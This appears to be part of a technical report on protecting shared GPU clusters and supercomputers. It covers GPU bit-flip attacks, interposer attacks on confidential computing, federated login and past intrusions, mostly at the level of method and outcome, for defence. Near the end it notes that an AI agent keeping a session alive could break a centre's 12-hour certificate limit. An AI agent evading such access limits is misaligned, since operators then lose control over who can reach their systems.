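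*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then greatly increased the number of bit flips. Earlier attacks had opened decoy rows as often as the rows that caused the flips. GPUThor opens the rows that cause flips several times more often than the decoys, and times its accesses to exploit gaps between the chip's protective refreshes. When the memory had no error correction, the attack took over a host in about a minute.

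| Attack | Flips per bank on an RTX A6000 | Result | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 | Damage to another tenant's model | Must be off | Makes no difference |
| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | Control of the host | Must be off | Must be off |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 | Control of the host | Must be off | Must be off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | Other tenants' GPU memory, then control of the host | Must be off | Can be on |
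| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | Crashes, control of the host | Can be on | Can be on in one rare case |

### How far error correction and the IOMMU help

On these cards, error correction stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the card repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, in which case the card wrongly flips a fourth, healthy bit and keeps running. Error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%, so some customers prefer to leave it off. *GPUHammer* notes that AWS and Google Cloud let customers turn it off from inside their virtual machines.

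The host's IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device can access. Without it, a program that controls the GPU's page tables can point them at the host's memory and overwrite the record of its own privileges. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off. Switching it on stops the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks from taking over the host. GPUBreach gets past it by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, as its developers explain in BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The GPU must still be able to write to some memory that the driver uses, so a driver that doesn't check the data there is open to attack.

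Error correction stopped all four attacks that preceded GPUThor. With error correction switched on, Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks of an A6000 and caused 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error crashes every program on the card and forces a reset. By causing roughly one such error an hour, a hostile tenant could keep the card out of service for more than a fifth of the day, given typical repair times.

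The attackers could also exploit errors that the card detected. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and the takeover needs less than one millisecond, but this works only if the IOMMU is off. The error that the card missed allowed a takeover with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bit flips took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

NVIDIA's current advice, relayed to research sites by OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computing for scientists, is to use error correction and the IOMMU together. According to the advice, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The GPUThor results fit that wording fairly well, since the takeover with both protections on reused the GPUBreach method and depended on one triple flip found on one card. But the A5000 the team tested was much more vulnerable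 than the A6000, and the cloud provider that rented it out gave customers no way to turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the exploit code goes public on 15 November, so operators of these cards have little time left.

### Data-centre chips with HBM memory

Nobody has publicly shown a bit-flip attack on a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in chips such as the A100 and H100. GPUThor's attack worked on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUThor also tested one gigabyte of memory on one GPU with HBM2, the A30, and found no flips. It found none on several other cards either, including the A10, L4 and L40.

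A failed attack on HBM may only mean that nobody has found the right pattern yet. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU that found flips after a row had been opened about 20,000 times, so the cells themselves are not immune. Newer HBM adds error correction inside the memory chip, and the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that support this use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. However, similar correction has not protected ordinary DDR5 memory from Rowhammer. Attacks can also improve quickly. On the A6000, the best known attack in 2025 produced two flips per bank, and a year later a better one produced more than 14,000.

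One proven advantage of data-centre chips is that, from the A100 onwards, they can confine a memory error to the program it affects. This makes it harder for a hostile tenant to crash other tenants' programs.

The leaks and the bit flips have mostly appeared on different hardware. The four cards that GPUThor broke don't offer hardware partitions, and the chips found to leak between partitions have not shown flips. An operator that moves tenants from a time-shared A6000 to partitions on an H100 therefore avoids every published bit-flip takeover, but still has to accept some leakage.

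### When sharing a chip is acceptable

All the attacks in this section require the attacker to run its own program on the GPU. A customer who only sends prompts to a model run by the operator can't time its own reads or choose which memory rows the GPU opens. Such customers can share a chip if the serving software is sound. Noor and colleagues warn that some serving systems reuse stored work from one customer's prompts for another's, which can reveal what the first customer asked. The operator should turn off this reuse between customers.

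Tenants who run their own code need stricter treatment. They should share a chip only if each can accept that a neighbour might learn what it is running and when, and only if none of them keeps a valuable secret on the machine that is short enough to leak.

| Tenants | Acceptable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Projects of one organisation that trust each other | Any of the three methods |
| Strangers who only send requests to the operator's model | A shared chip, with no reuse of stored prompts between customers |
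| Strangers who run their own code on ordinary data | Hardware partitions on an HBM chip, each in its own virtual machine |
| Tenants with valuable weights, patient data or long-lived keys | A whole chip each, in its own virtual machine, with the IOMMU on |
| Tenants that need RAND's level 4 | At least a whole machine each |

The table omits time-slicing between unrelated customers because page tables would then be the main barrier between them, and the 2026 attacks corrupt page tables. The GH200 doesn't qualify for the third row because its partitions are available only with containers and a shared driver.

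Renting each tenant a whole card does not by itself protect the host. In the GPUThor attack with error correction on, the attacker had sole use of the card and still took over the host. Attaching the whole card to one tenant's virtual machine limits the damage, because the driver then runs inside that virtual machine and the IOMMU confines the card to the virtual machine's memory. A successful attack should then compromise only the virtual machine, which the tenant already controls.

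An operator that can't afford this separation for every customer can at least limit what an attacker gains from a leak. Credentials that expire within minutes are much less useful than a permanent storage key, even if both leak equally fast.

### Testing a configuration

The operator should first check on each host that error correction is on, that tenants can't turn it off, and that the IOMMU is actually restricting the GPU. Enabling the IOMMU in the BIOS may have no effect if the operating system ignores the setting. The operator should also list the tenants that share each card, the sharing method and the driver.

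A leak test needs two test tenants on the same chip, one to send and one to receive. The code for PAGE404 is public, and an operator of GH200 machines can use it directly. The sender and receiver should first run without partitions, to confirm that the channel works, and then in two partitions set up exactly as customers would get them. If bits still arrive, the operator can measure the speed and calculate how long the smallest secret on the machine would take to leak. Other chips may lack the counters PAGE404 uses, so even if the test finds no leak there, they could still leak through page faults or address translation.

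Bit-flip tests can get a card marked as defective, so they should run on a spare. Each unrepairable error makes the GPU retire a row of memory, and the ninth such error in one bank marks the card as defective. GPUThor reached that point in less than 18 hours. The spare should be the same model as the production cards, with memory from the same manufacturer. Finding flips is a good reason to stop sharing that model. Because results vary widely even between matching cards, finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

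On production machines, the operator should set alerts for sudden rises in corrected errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. These alerts can miss errors, according to Lin and colleagues, because the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and a triple flip that the card miscorrects doesn't retire a row. When an alert fires, the operator should move the other tenants off the card at once and investigate afterwards, because the attacker may need less than two minutes to finish.

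## Protecting a workload from the operator of the building

Virtual machines and GPU partitions isolate tenants from each other, but the operator controls both. On an ordinary host, an administrator can copy the memory of a running virtual machine, including any model weights and encryption keys in it, without having to bypass that isolation.

Confidential computing aims to protect a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer therefore trusts the chip maker instead of the operator. This works fairly well against an administrator who has only software access, but much less well against someone who can open the server. Intel and AMD say openly that they don't protect against such physical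 attacks.

### How a tenant's weights reach the GPU

Suppose that a tenant keeps an encrypted model on the operator's disks and wants to run it on a rented server. With current Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the steps are roughly these:

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and creates a new key for it. It encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory, and the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold the key.
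2. The CPU takes a fingerprint of the software that started and signs it. This is attestation, a signed statement by hardware of what it is and which software it runs. The tenant checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. The GPU restarts in a confidential mode, in which a firewall blocks the host from a protected region of the GPU's memory.
4. The driver inside the virtual machine and a small processor inside the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive session keys from it and use them to protect the data that passes between them.
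5. Software in the virtual machine checks a second signed report, this time from the GPU.
6. The tenant's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights, but only if both checks succeed.

Intel's technology for the first two steps is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The order of steps 4 and 5 can vary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

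The memory encryption doesn't extend to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that code and data must sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU processes them. The firewall keeps the host's software out of that memory. Physical probing is difficult because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and opening the package may well destroy the chip.

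| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory key | The CPU, while the virtual machine runs | Encrypts the virtual machine's main memory |
| CPU attestation key | The CPU; Intel or AMD certifies it | Signs the report on the virtual machine |
| GPU identity key | A security processor inside the GPU; NVIDIA certifies it | Vouches for the key that signs the GPU's report |
| Session keys (44 on an H100) | The tenant's virtual machine and the GPU | Protect data and commands on the link between them |
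| Data key | The tenant, or a key service it chooses | Decrypts the stored weights |

The operator holds none of these keys unless the tenant hands over the data key, for instance by using the operator's key service. The tenant still has to trust the CPU vendor and NVIDIA to have designed the chips well and to guard their signing keys. The check also depends on two online NVIDIA services, one that lists revoked certificates and one that supplies the approved firmware fingerprints. Finally, the tenant has to trust its own software. The virtual machine configures the GPU and holds all the data before the GPU gets it, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine gets everything.

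Gu and colleagues list availability as outside the system's goals, so the operator can still switch the server off.

### What researchers could inspect in NVIDIA's system

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested a single H100 in an AMD server. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the team could modify them to record what the drivers sent to the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, its platform for running programs on GPUs, so the team had to infer how these work from intercepted traffic and NVIDIA's patents.

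Researchers first tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control-register space from the host. In normal mode, about 8% returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and only 1,042 positions (0.02%) returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document what those positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether they matter, and the researchers asked the company to explain them.

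The team then traced the six routes data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All of them pass through ordinary memory that the host can read.

| Route | What a hostile host can still see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Reads unencrypted headers; may reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | May infer the size of large transfers from their timing |
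| Reports of memory faults | Sees when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Sees queue positions and completion signals, and might redirect commands, though signatures may prevent this |
| Wiping of freed GPU memory | Sees the wiping commands; can tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown |

These leaks reveal details about the work, such as when it happens and how much data moves. The team did not report recovering any weights or prompts, and it concluded that NVIDIA's system protects most bulk transfers. The study's main gap is the CUDA route in the last row, which carries the weights and datasets that a tenant most wants to protect. The researchers think this route must encrypt them, but they describe this as reasoned speculation.

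Their test platform also didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs, which large models need. On the H100's generation, NVIDIA handled this by giving one tenant the whole group of connected GPUs. The newer B300 can divide the group into confidential partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs while tenants share the switches that connect them. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a tenant on the B300 can verify the CPU, the GPU's mode and the apparent health of the connections, but can't yet verify the operator's switch-management software or the routes the operator has set. Encryption on the links should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the tenant still has to trust the operator's account of how the switches are set up.

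### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, three attacks showed that someone with access to the server can defeat the CPU's half of this arrangement. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
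| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The server and control of its operating system | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The attacks exploit a compromise in server processors. To encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, these processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. An observer who sees the text repeat can work out some of the original data. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers avoided this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte on servers.

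KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. It names data-centre maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance as possible attackers. Intel confirms that the attack gives read and write access to SGX memory and can expose SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) reports that it can also forge attestation on AMD servers.

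WireTap only reads the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the equipment from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the most damage to attestation. It extended WireTap to newer servers and to TDX, the technology behind many confidential GPU workloads. The researchers took the signing key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They then presented an NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own, so they could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads unprotected, without having to break the GPU.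 Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could build theirs.

A dishonest operator therefore doesn't need to attack the server a tenant is using. It can extract a key from one of its own servers, use it to forge a report, and wait for the tenant to send its data key to a machine whose contents the operator can read.

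*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed of the key that signs their attestation reports. Anyone with a processor's seed should be able to forge that processor's reports. Milan is an older generation, but an operator that wants to cheat can choose to use it.

### The vendors' position, and why it matters after a seizure

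Intel and AMD both treat attacks that require physical access as outside the scope of their products. Intel didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newer TEE.fail attack doesn't change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Intel offers an integrity mode on some recent processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, the TEE.fail attack works on those processor generations, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption with an update.

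The vendors stated this limit years ago, but many customers buy confidential computing precisely because they don't want to trust the operator, who has the easiest physical access. NVIDIA's threat model adds to the confusion. It includes an attacker who taps the link between CPU and GPU or removes the GPU from the server, yet the GPU's protection depends on a virtual machine whose memory Intel and AMD don't defend against the same attacker.

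The exclusion is a tolerable risk in ordinary times, because an attacker has to get past the guards, take a server out of service, fit the equipment and leave unnoticed. But a captor, such as an occupying state, commands the guards and can take as long as it likes. The vendors' promise therefore doesn't cover a tenant whose building has been seized and who has nobody else to rely on.

To fit an interposer, the captor normally has to switch the server off, which erases the CPU's key for the running virtual machine. Restarting the workload requires the data key, and if the tenant's key service refuses to release it, the captor can't decrypt the disks. This doesn't protect a workload that started after the interposer was fitted.

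### Proving whose machine it is

Since attestation doesn't show where a machine is, Intel advises customers to find out how well the owner protects it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to check at least who the owner is. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique number, and the tenant checks that this number matches the one in the attestation report. An attacker who copies the certificate gains nothing, because the report from their own machine carries a different number. The check added about five milliseconds in tests on rented Intel servers.

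Intel and AMD have similar schemes. Intel's covers only its own processors, and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers, while Sakurai's prototype works across Intel, AMD and Arm. (The Arm tests used an emulator, because no suitable hardware was available.)

This would have stopped the dishonest stranger with one server at home. It wouldn't by itself stop a captor, because a seized server keeps its valid certificate. If the captor extracts the server's attestation key, it could also forge reports elsewhere that match the certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

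After a seizure, the owner can revoke a server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD to act. This works only if the owner keeps its signing key away from the site and tenants check the list of revoked certificates, a check that is optional in the prototype. Both must also act quickly. If a captor can repeat WireTap in 45 minutes, downloading the list once a day is far too slow.

### Rivals under one roof

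A colocation landlord normally has no login to its tenants' servers, so the threat it poses is almost entirely physical. Confidential computing helps least against physical attacks.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that colocation invites tampering. They are concerned about American and Chinese companies that rent space in the same building, especially in Southeast Asia, where both are short of room. Short-term contractors constantly swap servers, and landlords rarely say who else is on the floor. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman consider keycard doors, cameras and access logs easy to get around.

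The argument is plausible, and the price of an interposer strengthens it. But the article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a company that lost model weights this way. According to the article, colocation sites make up more than 90% of public data centres but hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The risk is probably greatest for companies that run finished models at many rented sites close to their users.

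Landlords and tenants usually respond with cages, seals and escorts. The table reasons from how each measure works and not from trials.

| Measure | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked cage | Neighbours, and contractors working for them | The landlord, if it keeps a key; cables and power outside the cage |
| Numbered seals on servers | Show that someone has opened a server | Don't stop anyone; useless if nobody compares the numbers with a list kept elsewhere |
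| Escorted access | Contractors who would otherwise work alone | An escort who works for the landlord or can't recognise an altered part |
| Inspection of new parts | Crude substitutions | Parts that look identical to the original |

Seals deserve more attention than they usually get, because an attack like Battering RAM may leave nothing in the logs but still requires someone to open the server and switch it off. A broken seal together with an unexplained restart is good reason to take the server out of use and change every key it has held. However, all four measures depend on the building's operator being honest, and someone who seizes the servers can ignore them.

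Regulation currently adds little protection in the United States. According to Shah and Feldman, a January 2025 rule that would have kept model weights on separate servers from other companies' data is effectively dead. The Commerce Department also shelved a plan in early 2026 to restrict Chinese equipment in American data centres. Shah and Feldman want companies with advanced models to at least find out who their neighbours are. A tenant can ask for a contract that requires the operator to identify its neighbours and give notice before a new one moves in.

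### Keys inside the building or outside it

Suppose two tenants run identical confidential servers in the same facility, and the operator later turns hostile. Both tenants store encrypted weights on the operator's disks and have an encrypted backup in another city. The first keeps its data key in a key service inside the facility. The second keeps its data key in its own office, and its servers have to request it over the network whenever they start.

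| Event | Keys inside | Keys outside |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies the disks | It may find the key in the same building | The copies are unreadable |
| It inspects running workloads from the host | Memory is encrypted | Memory is encrypted |
| It fits an interposer and restarts the server | The key service releases the key as usual | The tenant can refuse |
| The tenant wants to resume elsewhere | It needs a spare copy of the key | It can decrypt its backup at once |
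| The outside network link fails on a normal day | Servers restart normally | Servers that restart stay down |

Whether each tenant keeps control of its weights depends on the third row. The first tenant's key service confirms that the hardware is genuine and the software is correct, so it releases the key into memory that the operator can now read. The second tenant avoids this only if somebody intervenes. If its office also releases keys automatically to any server that passes attestation, the operator gets both tenants' weights. Moving the keys out of the building lets the tenant refuse to release them, but someone still has to notice that something is wrong.

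A sensible rule is to release keys automatically after planned restarts and to require a person's approval after all others. If, for illustration, each server restarts unexpectedly once a month, a tenant with 100 servers would need about three approvals a day. That is a reasonable amount of work to protect valuable weights, though a server that fails at night may stay down until morning. The approver should call someone they know at the site and be able to stop all key releases at once if nobody answers.

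The tenant should also use a separate key for each model and dataset, so that a compromised server exposes only those it had opened. Chuang and colleagues attacked one computer on Secret, a blockchain network in which many computers shared a master key, and obtained the key that protected the whole network.

Neither tenant is safe from an operator that prepared in advance. If a technician fitted an interposer during earlier maintenance, the operator may have collected the data key the next time the server started, wherever the tenant stored it. The second tenant can still refuse every later request, but this doesn't help if the operator already has the key.

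## Letting in users from other organisations

An attacker who can log in as an approved user doesn't need a hypervisor flaw or an interposer. Shared facilities are especially exposed to this because most of their users work for someone else and the operator may never meet them. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI, reports that the system had about 850 projects and 3,800 users in July 2026 (BriCS, 2026). That is more than 100 users for every member of staff, and the centre takes on about 1,000 new projects a year.

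The operator can give each outside user a local account, with a password or key that it issues and stores itself. Or it can use federated access, which admits users once their home organisation's login system, called the identity provider, has authenticated them.

### Who someone is, and what they may use

Under federated access, a user's home organisation establishes who they are (authentication), while the operator still decides what they may use (authorisation).

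Supercomputer centres have traditionally both confirmed users' identities and decided who gets access. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Isambard team did not want to hold users' credentials. Isambard's system sends people to MyAccessID, a European login service for researchers, to confirm their identity, then checks its own access lists. MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, which links over 80 federations with more than 8,000 identity and service providers, so many researchers can use a login they already have.

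Very few of the millions of people who could prove their identity this way can use the machine. According to BriCS's *Setup* page, a person needs a place on an active award or an invitation to a project even to enter the portal.

### From a university login to the cluster

Most users of a supercomputer connect with SSH, the standard program for working on a remote machine. A user keeps a private key on their own computer and normally leaves the matching public key on every machine they want to use. Isambard-AI adds a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key may log in until a particular time. For a university researcher the process runs roughly like this:

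1. The project's leader invites the researcher at one e-mail address. The researcher can't forward the invitation to a different one.
2. The researcher runs a small program called Clifton, which opens the centre's portal in a web browser.
3. The portal passes the browser to MyAccessID, which passes it to the university's login page. The researcher types the password there, so the supercomputer centre never receives it.
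4. The university's identity provider returns a signed statement of who the researcher is. MyAccessID checks it and sends the centre a statement of its own.
5. The centre looks the person up in its access lists. Someone with no project gets no further.
6. The centre's certificate authority signs a certificate for the researcher's SSH key. It covers the researcher's projects and expires after 12 hours.
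7. The researcher connects through a gateway machine to a login node, which checks the certificate and opens an account that belongs to one project.

StackHPC, a company that worked on the design, points out that operators who use ordinary web logins still need another way to install, replace and revoke SSH keys. Step 6 fills this gap with certificates, so an old key stops working unless the user logs in again. Other centres can copy the arrangement because Bristol has released both Clifton and the certificate authority as open source, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

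A small number of British universities don't fully support MyAccessID. Their researchers can ask for what BriCS calls an "IDP of last resort" account. The centre should review these accounts more often than the rest, because when a researcher leaves, the university may close their university login but not this account.

Watson and colleagues describe a closed environment for health data in which the centre has also handed over part of the authorisation decision. The outside organisation controls which researchers may submit jobs, and the centre can't see into the space where those jobs run. The centre could presumably shut down the whole space, but it would have to rely on the outside organisation to remove one person.

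### Limiting what one login can reach

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) calls for protecting the system against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage", and requires strong authentication and limited-duration tokens throughout.

The design divides the service into zones. Ordinary users enter through an access zone, while administrators use separate accounts and reach the management zone through a public cloud provider's identity service and a private network. Administrators who also do research have a second account for it. There is no global administrator, so someone who steals one administrator's login gets only the powers of that role. Programs inside the system must also prove their identity to each other, which makes it harder for an intruder in one zone to pose as a trusted service in another.

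An externally managed switch can cut off users if the site's own staff can't act. The centre also forwards its logs to an outside security partner.

### Uneven identity providers

The Isambard team identifies a weakness in its own design. The supercomputer centre relies on identity providers that offer different levels of assurance. One university might check a passport before creating an account and require a second factor at every login, while another might do neither.

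Australia has the same problem. The Australian Access Federation (AAF, 2025) reports work on what identity providers must do to meet an international set of assurance levels before their users can use the services of NCI, a national supercomputing centre. Stricter levels would exclude some legitimate researchers until their universities meet them.

To see why the weakest providers matter, suppose a cluster accepts users from 100 universities, and each university's identity provider has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that at least one of them falls is

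1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If the cluster has 3,800 users spread evenly across the universities, each university has 38. The attacker could pose as those 38 people, or 1% of the users.

This assumes that all providers carry the same risk and fail independently, but many universities buy their login system from the same few suppliers. If all 100 depended on one supplier with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of any compromise would fall from 63% to 1%, but the attacker could then pose as any of the 3,800 users. Both cases expose an average of 38 users a year, but the second could close the whole facility. An operator can reduce both risks by checking a second factor itself, at least for administrators and sensitive projects, so that a false statement from a university isn't enough to gain access.

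### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders spread between European supercomputers that did not share a login system. Security Magazine reported that ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, disabled access on 11 May after attackers exploited its login nodes. The security team of EGI, a European network of research data centres, said an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

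*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is the most detailed public account, and comes from the University of Bath, whose machine, Balena, had 400 users. Davenport, who commanded the university's response, explains that experienced researchers and their students collect accounts on as many machines as they can. SSH keeps one file of the machines a user has visited and another of settings for reaching them, so an intruder who can read a user's files also learns which machines to try next. If the user has stored a private key among those files without a passphrase, the intruder can log in to those machines at once. Administrators can't prevent this, because they hold only the public half of the key and can't tell how well a user protects the private half.

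Bath received its first warning at 23:23 on 11 May, in an e-mail with an uninformative subject line. The next evening Davenport authorised a block on connections out of Balena. At 15:27 on 13 May, 40 hours after the warning, the administrator announced that Balena was offline. During that time, Bath's mail system had been marking messages about the incident as spam. On the night of 13 May, another centre warned that an intruder there had gained full administrator rights and had probably brought a tool for altering logs.

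The damage could have spread beyond Balena because its users logged in with their main university passwords. There was no evidence that the intruders had recorded any passwords, but nobody could rule it out, so everyone who had used Balena in the affected period had to choose a new one. Davenport decided not to force a reset on all 25,000 university users, who were about to start online exams. Balena came back online on 22 May, although the team still didn't know how the intruders had gained administrator rights. At the University of Duisburg-Essen, the supercomputer magnitUDE went offline in May and resumed restricted operation only in September.

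The earlier Isambard machine also went offline. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record no evidence that anyone had broken in, but Isambard's staff scrambled passwords and forced users to change their keys. The machine kept processing jobs while offline until staff purged the last ones, so blocking logins doesn't stop work that is already running. RWTH Aachen's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) reports that its own machine was unaffected as far as it knew, but still tells people with accounts at affected centres to change their passwords and keys.

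The motive is still disputed. EGI's team described cryptocurrency mining in two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", SecurityWeek reported. According to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh, which hosted ARCHER, told the press that reports of mining there were incorrect. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

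The phrase "disjoined federation", from the title of a talk by a member of CERN's staff, *Attacking disjoined federation the old way* (Brillault, 2020), is apt because the users had in effect built a federation out of their own keys, but nobody could switch it off from one place. Certificates like those on Isambard-AI would probably have slowed the intruders' spread, because a private key stolen from a login node doesn't work without a current certificate. They would not have fixed the flaw that gave intruders administrator rights once they were in.

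Two weeks after the attack, British supercomputer staff discussed using such certificates and requiring a second factor. Some asked whether a second factor was excessive and would hinder research, since automated programs often need to reconnect with nobody present. A 12-hour certificate is a reasonable compromise because the researcher logs in once in the morning and programs can reuse the certificate for the rest of the day.

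### The Entra flaw of 2025

The Isambard design depends on each identity provider vouching only for its own users. In 2025 a security researcher found that Entra ID, the identity provider for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud, did not always enforce this. Each customer has its own directory of users, but the researcher could have used a token (a digital pass) from a test directory to impersonate any user in almost any other customer's directory, including its most powerful administrators.

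*One Token to rule them all*, the researcher's account, traces this to two faults. Microsoft's internal services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old programming interface failed to check which customer a token came from. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and classes it as a flaw in a hosted service, which customers can't patch themselves.

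The tokens bypassed customers' access policies, worked for 24 hours, and could not be revoked during that time. An attacker could have read a customer's directory without leaving any record. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but it made them look like the work of a genuine administrator.

The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but customers can't fully confirm this because they have no record of what an attacker might have read. The researcher also estimated that an attacker could have gathered enough information to compromise most customers within minutes by following the guest accounts that link their directories, but never tried this on other people's systems. Separate national versions of the cloud were probably safe from an attack launched in the public one,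 though the researcher couldn't test them.

An attacker who controlled a university's directory could have signed in to outside services that trust it, possibly including a supercomputer. The university's strong passwords and second factors would not have prevented this. Registration by invitation would still have helped, because a newly created account would belong to no project, so the attacker would have had to take over an existing member's account. The greater danger for a centre like Bristol's would be a similar flaw in the cloud service that its administrators use.

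### How much a short lifetime helps

If a thief steals a credential just after the system issues it, a one-year key gives the thief 8,760 hours and an Isambard-AI certificate gives 12:

8,760 ÷ 12 = 730

The shorter lifetime cuts the exposure 730-fold if nobody notices the theft, the thief can't renew the credential, and access ends when it expires. The reduction is smaller if someone notices the theft before the key expires. At Bath, the period under attack began on 3 May and Balena went offline on 13 May, so a stolen key was useful there for about ten days at most, and the certificate would have cut that 20-fold. A thief who needs only an hour to copy a model can do it with either credential.

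The other two assumptions often fail as well. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) describes how a US physics laboratory gives its computing jobs access tokens that last only three hours, because the tokens travel widely and are easy to steal. The refresh token used to obtain new access tokens lasts four weeks and can be renewed indefinitely. The three-hour limit hardly affects a thief who gets the refresh token.

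| Credential | Lifetime | How a thief could keep access for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSH key | Until someone removes it | No need to |
| Isambard-AI certificate | 12 hours | Keep a session open, or stay on the user's computer until the next login |
| Fermilab access token | 3 hours | Steal the refresh token too |
| Fermilab refresh token | 4 weeks | Renew it |
| Microsoft's internal token, before the fix | 24 hours | Request another |

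SSH checks a certificate when a connection starts, so an open session can outlast it. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* page says sessions close after 24 hours without input, but this doesn't affect an intruder who stays active. The centre therefore bans sessions that persist after the user disconnects, and may end them without warning. Its terms also forbid any attempt to get round the 12-hour limit, "including by AI agents". A user who asks an agent to keep a long task going could easily break this rule by accident, so the centre also has to look for such sessions.

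### Federation or local accounts

Federation suits a facility with thousands of users from many organisations, because universities usually know when someone leaves and a supercomputer centre often doesn't. Local accounts can be better for a small site whose staff know every user, or for one that must keep running without outside connections.

| Event | Local accounts | Federated access with short certificates |
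|---|---|---|
| A researcher leaves their university | Access continues until someone tells the operator | New logins fail once the university closes the account |
| An attacker takes over a university's identity provider | Little direct effect | The attacker can pose as that university's users until the operator blocks it |
| The connection to the identity provider fails | Logins continue | Nobody can get a new certificate, and old ones expire within 12 hours |
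| An intruder copies the operator's login records | Passwords or keys may work elsewhere | There are no home passwords to steal |
| A captor controls the hosts | The captor can keep old accounts and add new ones | The captor can bypass the login system |

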